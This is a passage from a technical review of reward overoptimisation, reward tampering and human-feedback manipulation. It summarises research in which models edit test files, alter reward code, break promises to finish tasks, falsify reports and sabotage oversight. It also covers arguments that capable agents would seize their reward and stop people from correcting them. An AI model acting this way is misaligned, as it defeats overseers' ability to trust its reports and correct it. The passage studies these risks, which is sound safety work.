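The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then used it to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

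"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, since simple regressional Goodhart can't make the gold score fall. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Enlarging the assistant from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made surprisingly little difference to the amount of optimisation at which the gold score peaked.

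Gao and colleagues judged the models behind these curves too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. Later models have shown that kind of ability. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. This undermines the assumption that models can't manipulate the proxy deliberately, so curves measured on weak models are poor evidence about models that can look for a way around their grader. The experiment doesn't provide new coefficients for the formulas.

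The gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment also can't capture cases where that judgement is wrong, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object.

### Why rare, very large errors matter

The harm from selection depends heavily on how often the proxy makes very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. A power law, such as one where $P(X > x)$ falls like $x^{-3}$, has a heavy tail, while the normal distribution has a light one.

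El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of $G$. They then select the fraction with the highest $M$ and make that fraction steadily smaller.

| Goal $G$ | Error $\xi$ | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | $G$ keeps rising, though its correlation with $M$ among the top scorers slowly fades |
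| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | $G$ rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | $G$ rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than $G$ | $M$ becomes an excellent guide to $G$ |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail than $G$ | $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top scorers |

The power-law cases go wrong because errors that pass a higher threshold overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the density of the error falls like $x^{-5}$. Errors that exceed $x$ then do so by an average of $x/3$. An answer of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to score 10 or more, and answers of that quality that reach 10 have an average score of 13. An answer of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that reach 10 have an average score of 13.3. Among the answers that score at least 10, the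 worse ones therefore score higher on average. With an exponential error, the average overshoot is the same at every threshold, so quality merely levels off.

As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the initial correlation between goal and measure. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14% but nothing stricter, and keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, they estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 would still be informative at a selection rate of about one in 50 billion. Developers who report only a correlation therefore omit what matters most for heavy selection, which is how heavy the tails of the error distribution are.

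In the cases so far, the errors were independent of quality, and the worst result was a return to the unselected average. If the errors depend on quality, selection can push quality below that average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but extreme errors are most likely for the worst outcomes. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. They also simulate a recommender system whose measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the setting that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, against 56,539 for the best setting available. They don't offer this as strong evidence about real recommender systems, but it shows that an ordinary-looking feedback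 loop is enough to produce the effect.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then under strict selection

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

They assume $a > b$, which guarantees that the goal keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart because the goal rises even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero among the top scorers. In fact, the fraction is positive whenever the measure and goal start out positively correlated, so a proxy that is jointly normal with the goal and looks useful at first never turns harmful.

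Their other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is small. Expected quality then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, at the rate $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ is a shape parameter, with larger values giving a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and $m = 10$, quality falls to about 0.01 if $b = 3$ but to 0.0001 if $b = 5$, so a lighter tail is not always safer. Which answers receive the large errors matters at least as much. The error in the three-output example has no tail, but selection still ruins quality because the proxy overrates the worst answer.

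### Why a KL penalty may not help

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model, may not protect against all this if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. For any target proxy reward and any KL allowance above zero, some policy reaches the target within the allowance.

The policy does this by behaving almost exactly like the starting model and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the starting model's answers score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so that one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A new policy gives such answers one time in a thousand. Its average reward rises by more than 10 points, at a cost of roughly

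$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

If the probability fell like $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would add about 10 nats to the penalty, or 500 times as much. Under a heavy tail, extremely high scores aren't rare enough for the penalty to prevent them.

If the reward's heavy tail comes from error, these occasional high-reward answers may be no better than usual. The reward can then grow without limit while true quality stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in their theorems optimisation fails to improve true quality rather than reducing it. They also note that training won't necessarily find such policies, since other policies earn high reward too.

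The outlook is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Loosening the penalty can then raise quality as far as one likes, provided quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of a chat model's answers looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for text that would earn extreme scores. Using their best find 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. These results are evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although no search can cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

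That doesn't explain why the curves of Gao and colleagues fall, if their reward models also had light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality depend on each other. They describe a proxy that rates excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have a light tail. Even so, an extremely high score will almost always belong to a middling answer with a large error in its favour, so stricter selection can't raise quality beyond the middling range.

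Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails. The coding assistant's tests already do this, since the maximum score is ten out of ten, but stored answers still get full marks. In other tasks, a limit creates a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both receive the minimum reward.

### When a capable agent has a fixed objective

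The harm so far has mostly been poor answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimising a proxy would leave the designers worse off than if the agent had done nothing useful. It studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.

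Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the true reward from the best policy chosen without any information, such as that of an untrained network. This policy is useless but harmless, because doing serious damage takes skill. The second is the true reward when a highly capable agent optimises an arbitrary objective. They expect this reward to be near zero, on a scale where the designers' current situation is well above zero. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two baselines.

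Their main theorem says how much information a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. Let $I(r^*;\hat r)$ be the number of bits the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. Then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The number $v$ is the result of optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome: the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

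The KL term grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because identifying one then takes more information. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If the safe outcome at the top of the proxy's ranking is unattainable, the next attainable one must be safe too, and so on down the list.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy for success is few power cuts and code that passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Power cuts become rarer while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could rule out this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance. They estimate that specifying one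 outcome might take terabytes of information, and that designers would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem doesn't give such figures by itself. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes, which any large set of human comparisons could exceed. According to the paper's analysis, the KL term reflects how rare safe outcomes are, and it can be far smaller than the information needed to describe one outcome in full. The pessimistic conclusion requires safe outcomes to be extremely rare among those a capable agent might pursue, or each outcome to be extremely hard to attain.

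The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real reward models do generalise, so one trained on people's dislike of a particular blackout will probably give low scores to other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, with no generalisation between groups, and argue that the bound can remain just as large. A critic's main objection could be that human preferences have more structure across groups than this assumes. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a model that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed parameters, since such a model may not be optimising anything when people use it.

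A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However small a nonzero limit is set on the information a proxy contains, some proxy within that limit beats the harmless baseline at some level of optimisation pressure. The only substantial condition is that some of the equally good uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Limited capability can therefore be beneficial as well as safe, just as four samples were better than either one or a hundred in the three-output example. The theorem proves that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

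### Stopping early

Developers can try to stop optimising before quality declines by training for fewer steps, taking fewer samples or penalising KL divergence more heavily. Maier and colleagues recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a model too small to optimise further. They argue that nobody can know beforehand where the decline will begin, because people can't express the true goal mathematically and so can't know the tail of the proxy's error distribution. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose systems.

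Their argument supports caution better than it supports that default. An unknown tail isn't necessarily heavy, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest light tails. Developers can also look for the point where quality starts to fall by having people carefully rate a sample of answers at intervals during training. This depends on the ratings being accurate. If the proxy and the raters both overrate polished answers with hidden bugs, the ratings will keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

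*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. In a finite environment, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function then corresponds to the direction in the space of these descriptions that increases the reward fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until the limits of the environment force it to turn. If the true objective's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's, any step less than $90^\circ - \theta$ away from the proxy's direction also improves the true objective, so training can safely continue until a step breaks this condition. To use the rule, designers need an upper limit on $\theta$, so they must already know roughly how wrong their proxy is.

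A single stopping point also has to serve many different requests, so one that suits most of them will over-optimise some and stop too early on others. In the three-output example, four samples are best when C's probability is 2%. If C's probability were 20%, with A and B at 40% each, even a second sample would lower the average, from 0.680 to 0.672. If C's probability were 0.2%, eight samples would be best, and a hundred would still average 0.81.

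Stopping early also leaves the proxy's error uncorrected. The reward model still scores C above A, and anyone who later samples more heavily or resumes training will run into the same problem. Developers could correct the reward model with new comparisons and then optimise further.

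## Would a capable system interfere with its own reward?

Correcting a reward model helps only if the agent does not interfere with the correction. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the agent that maximised observed reward did best by avoiding the user who would have repaired its reward function. Several researchers argue that any sufficiently capable agent would do something similar. Their argument is strong for an agent that chooses actions by predicting how much reward they will produce. Critics doubt that training produces such agents, and experiments on language models since 2024 partly support both sides.

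### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. The agent weights each environment by a prior probability and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. No computer could run this agent, but it shows what a perfect planner would do.

They then place a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, but the agent receives

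$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent chooses. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. It stands for any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to show a constant 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

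$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is 67% sure that the box exists. An agent that averages 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

Agents with other aims behave the same way. A goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached a goal, and the value of doing so halves with each step it takes. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough to make faking worthwhile. A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next input correctly, programs the box to produce something predictable. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It has little use for the box, because the output would tell it nothing new about the world outside. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best basis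 for general AI, although an agent that only wants knowledge has no particular reason to do the tasks people give it.

The argument becomes more worrying once the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only alternative program is a simple one that sets the reward to zero. The best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code, because it already gets the maximum reward from the box and can only lose it if its program is replaced. Here the box changes the reward but lets other information through, so the agent can still watch for threats.

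These conclusions depend on defining utility in terms of what the agent observes. Hibbard objects in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that designers could define it over the agent's model of the world instead. An agent that knows it is faking an observation would then gain nothing by it. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The objection shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent delude itself. But designers who take this route have to specify which facts about the world are valuable, and many use rewards because they can't specify them.

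### Two explanations of the same reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents.

Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is, so the usual gap between proxy and true objective doesn't arise. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

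The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. According to the box hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box and therefore tracks the state of the world. According to the camera hypothesis, or proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera sees. Both fit everything that has happened so far. They make different predictions only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it:

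| What the camera sees | Reward predicted by the box hypothesis | Reward predicted by the camera hypothesis | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box, showing 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A paper reading 1, while the box shows 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The experiment refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment of this kind could refute the camera hypothesis in favour of the box hypothesis, because the reward always arrives through the camera.

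An agent that maximises predicted reward would then try to control what the camera sees. People would object and switch it off, so its best plan includes stopping them. Cohen expects the agent to keep reducing the risk of losing its reward even after it has succeeded. For example, it would defend the camera against comets if that cut the risk from one in a million to one in ten million.

Telling the agent that covered readings don't count may not help. Suppose the designers press a button whenever a reward is invalid. The evidence fits a revised camera hypothesis just as well, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks an agent might ignore this hypothesis if it were made complicated enough, and would like researchers to investigate.

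### What the argument assumes

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six assumptions behind this conclusion and discusses how each could fail.

The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen argues that success in unfamiliar settings requires this. An agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of new video games must guess what earns points, test the guess and use the result. But much useful work is more familiar. A coding assistant trained at length on similar requests might do well from habit, without any hypothesis about its reward. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but not for agents that must keep finding out what people want.

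The argument also assumes that the agent judges sensibly when a test is worth the reward it might give up. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and controlling the camera would earn 1. A one-step test loses at most 0.6. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead should run the test if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%, but the threshold rises to 37.5% if it plans only five steps ahead. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't reason this way, so the assumption can fail. It might also fail by accident in systems that developers keep close to human behaviour, for example with a KL penalty. Cohen expects such restraints to become much less useful once reinforcement learning surpasses human ability in general.

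The argument fails if the agent dismisses the camera hypothesis from the start. A chess program probably would, because a chessboard is a far simpler world than a planet where a computer simulates chess and records who won. Developers could therefore keep agents in small artificial worlds, as with AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. This objection is weaker for language models, which have already learned about computers and graders from text.

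The agent must also be able to run tests without giving up much reward. An agent that cares only about the near future can't do this, and tests are useless to one that has stopped learning. Cohen thinks many developers will still want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning.

Cohen's remaining assumptions are that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people trying to stop it. One of Cohen's own designs avoids the first assumption by sealing the agent and its operator in together until the episode ends. The second is true almost by definition, because the essay considers only agents capable of taking over the world. Cohen doesn't expect AI that is only human-level to pose this danger itself, though it might help build AI that does.

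Cohen estimates the risk of catastrophe at above 35%, even using figures meant to favour optimists. Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by incautious developers would violate at least one assumption. These are personal estimates that also depend on forecasts about which countries will pass and enforce laws.

### Why training might not create a wish for reward

Cohen's list assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning generally won't produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can't have both.

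Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later, the robot learns that the button has this effect. In Turner's view, this knowledge gives the robot no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its interest in rubbish, not in the button. A robot that wants clean rooms might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

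One reply is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should eventually select policies that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, every update that favours reward also favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't treat that as their main aim.

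Some algorithms do provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. With enough repetitions, even a very distant reward affects what the agent does now. Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real-world agents, which would have to try every action and would probably destroy themselves in the process. If an agent never presses the reward button, it doesn't receive the update that would reinforce pressing it.

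Turner accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, would seize control of its reward. The disagreement is over whether real training moves systems towards AIXI. According to a note added in 2023, the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the effects of its actions. These include PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF.

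The essay's argument may not hold for language models. Turner asks why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls, but language models already know about graders from text, and the essay explicitly leaves their case out. Turner also acknowledges that very varied training might reinforce thoughts about reward, since solving mazes and writing sonnets have little else in common. Working out what the grader will accept could help a model in almost every task.

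Cohen replies that an agent can't be extremely good at earning reward in general without trying to earn it. In a new video game, a good player treats points as evidence of success, works out what causes them and then causes more. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately optimising reward, and expects an agent that learns the strategy in games to consider using it elsewhere. His argument shows that a versatile agent must use reward as information, but not that it would prefer a tampered score to a real win. For example, someone playing an arcade game can watch the score to learn the rules without wanting to open the machine and change it.

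The two also disagree about what human behaviour shows. Turner points out that people rarely pursue their brain's reward signal above everything else. Cohen answers that people have innate desires, such as sexual attraction, so their behaviour is a poor guide to systems that learn only from reward. But language models don't learn only from reward, because they acquire many habits from human text before reinforcement learning begins.

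An agent that doesn't want reward for its own sake could still have a reason to interfere. In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want to control the button to stop people from changing its values. If so, the robot that cares about clean rooms might hide the button without ever pressing it.

### Tampering in trained models

Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sycophancy to subterfuge* tested whether mild cheating could develop into reward tampering. Its curriculum began with political sycophancy, where the model earned reward for echoing a user's views. A later task rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Models trained on one stage began to cheat at the next without training on it.

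The model had access to the code that set its reward, but it tampered with that code in only about one trial in 730 and hid the tampering seven times. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless didn't significantly change the rate. Training away its sycophancy reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

The model rarely tampered with its reward, even though the researchers had told it that it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for planning. A planner like Cohen's that understood the code would have changed its reward far more often, so the result fits Turner's view better, at least for this model. The result is weak evidence about today's models, because Anthropic judged that production models of the time, such as Claude 3, were probably not very aware of their own situation.

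Tampering can also be a habit that training reinforces directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that lets the model change an exposed score field. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, and their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other settings only in limited ways. Turner's account can explain this without assuming any general desire for reward. The model happens to take an action that raises its score, and training strengthens that action. For the same reason, Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI early in training.

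In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that rewarding unintended behaviour can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning misbehaviour in situations unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward, can partly prevent emergent misalignment.

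*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini sabotaged oversight more often after being trained to reward-hack, while a comparison model without the hacking did so less. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, the same as its comparison model, but an internal feature that the paper associates with a toxic persona was more active in the hacking model. Whether reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the model, the training and the test.

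### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

None of these experiments shows directly whether a model cheats out of habit or because of what it believes about its grader. The model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence either, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research change the model's beliefs to see whether its behaviour changes too. They train the model to predict the text of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, that present an invented claim as fact. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

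Stating the claim in the prompt would be easier, but models can become suspicious. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test, and it submitted the code the user wanted.

Changing only a model's belief about what the grader likes isn't enough to show that the model is optimising for the grader's approval. If it learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts to write more of them, it might be assuming that users like them too. Early experiments ran into this problem. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must favour them too.

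The researchers therefore train two copies on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and another authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy's code shows the feature, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The gap is positive if a copy of the model follows the grader over the other authority, and negative if it does the reverse. A copy that ignores both produces the same rate either way, so its gap is zero.

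To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's preference for the grader. A bias in the documents could make a single gap misleading, but it wouldn't explain why two models that learned from the same documents have different gaps.

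They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly adopted the style the grader preferred, even when users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

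For a test with higher stakes, the documents set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the work. With about 300 runs per condition, the two checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
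|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it learned from any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed more when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so good behaviour can also come from following the grader. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

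In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint noted in its reasoning that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide its grade, made the promise and broke it. But models can also act to suit a grader without mentioning one. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to suit the grader in 39–42%.

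The method also detected a difference in models trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents concerned coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit test files.

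The comparison was with the original models, though, not with models given the same amount of reinforcement learning without a chance to cheat. Some of the increase may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, which also widened the gap in o3. The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

### Reward as an end or as a means

The o3 results count against a strong version of Turner's view, in which beliefs about reward hardly affect what a trained model does. They don't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise let the model finish the task and pass an intact test. To settle that question, a test would have to offer the model a higher score for leaving the task undone.

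A model may want the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means, for example to avoid modification or to gain influence later. The measurements by Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model follow what they believe the grader rewards. The difference matters when supervision weakens, because a model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect its plans. A model that wants approval for its own sake may keep looking for something to please, but its behaviour without a grader is hard to predict.

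*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines the o3 checkpoints more closely. The prompt asks for one kind of number but contains a hint that another kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It didn't follow a hint labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any stray text. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a person would read its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

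One commenter on the post argues that a model with a secret long-term plan wouldn't expose itself for such a small gain, which suggests that this model was seeking reward in the current episode. The reply is that cheating may not have looked risky to the model, since it had not yet been through safety training and might have expected its developers to deploy it anyway. A model could also start seeking reward as a means to another goal and then continue out of habit, without thinking about that goal each time.

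The reply is right that the behaviour is compatible with a long-term plan, but the behaviour isn't evidence of one. The same writer doubts that this model could have pursued a hidden goal coherently over a long period.

### What this says about released models

Users never received the late o3 checkpoint. The production version, which did have safety training, followed the reward hints less often. Commenters on the toy environment disagree about how much that training removed reward-seeking and how much it taught the model to recognise tests. According to one of them, production o3 still reward-hacked when people used it, so the training hadn't removed the behaviour entirely.

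The released, unmodified gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points on short Python tasks. The original Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points, but the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little effect on a model from another company. These results show that a released model can favour a grader's preferences on coding style, but not that either model would lie for reward, since the honesty tests used only the o3 checkpoints.

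Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The Fable result is closer to evidence of reward-seeking because the representation affected behaviour, but both results come from training, not ordinary use.

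A released model's cheating rate can't show whether it seeks reward, because models can also cheat out of habit. A more direct test would be to train copies of o3 from before and after safety training on the same pairs of documents. A much smaller gap after safety training would suggest that the training reduces reward-seeking, if the later model still absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences. A small gap could then mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method no longer works.

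## How human feedback gets manipulated

An assistant can win undeserved approval from people in four main ways. It can hide things from the rater, make wrong work look right, change what a person believes or wants, or shape the data that developers use to learn people's preferences.

Selection alone can produce all four, even in a model with no concept of an audience, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A model that plans can also use tricks that never came up in training. Planning matters most for changing what people want, because the benefit may come weeks later. If developers score each answer separately, training doesn't reward a reply for making the user easier to please next month, but a model that planned ahead might send that reply anyway. If developers scored months of use instead, training could reinforce such replies even in a model that doesn't plan.

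### Hiding what the rater cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands. The evaluator sees only a log of the output, and the assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages.

Let $G$ be the true value of everything that happened. The evaluator reads the log, forms a belief about which events could have produced it, and rates it by the value they expect, $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, when the designers want the highest average true value, $J$. The evaluator can err in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two average errors:

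$$\bar E^+ = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G)\big], \qquad \bar E^- = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, G - G_{\mathrm{obs}})\big].$$

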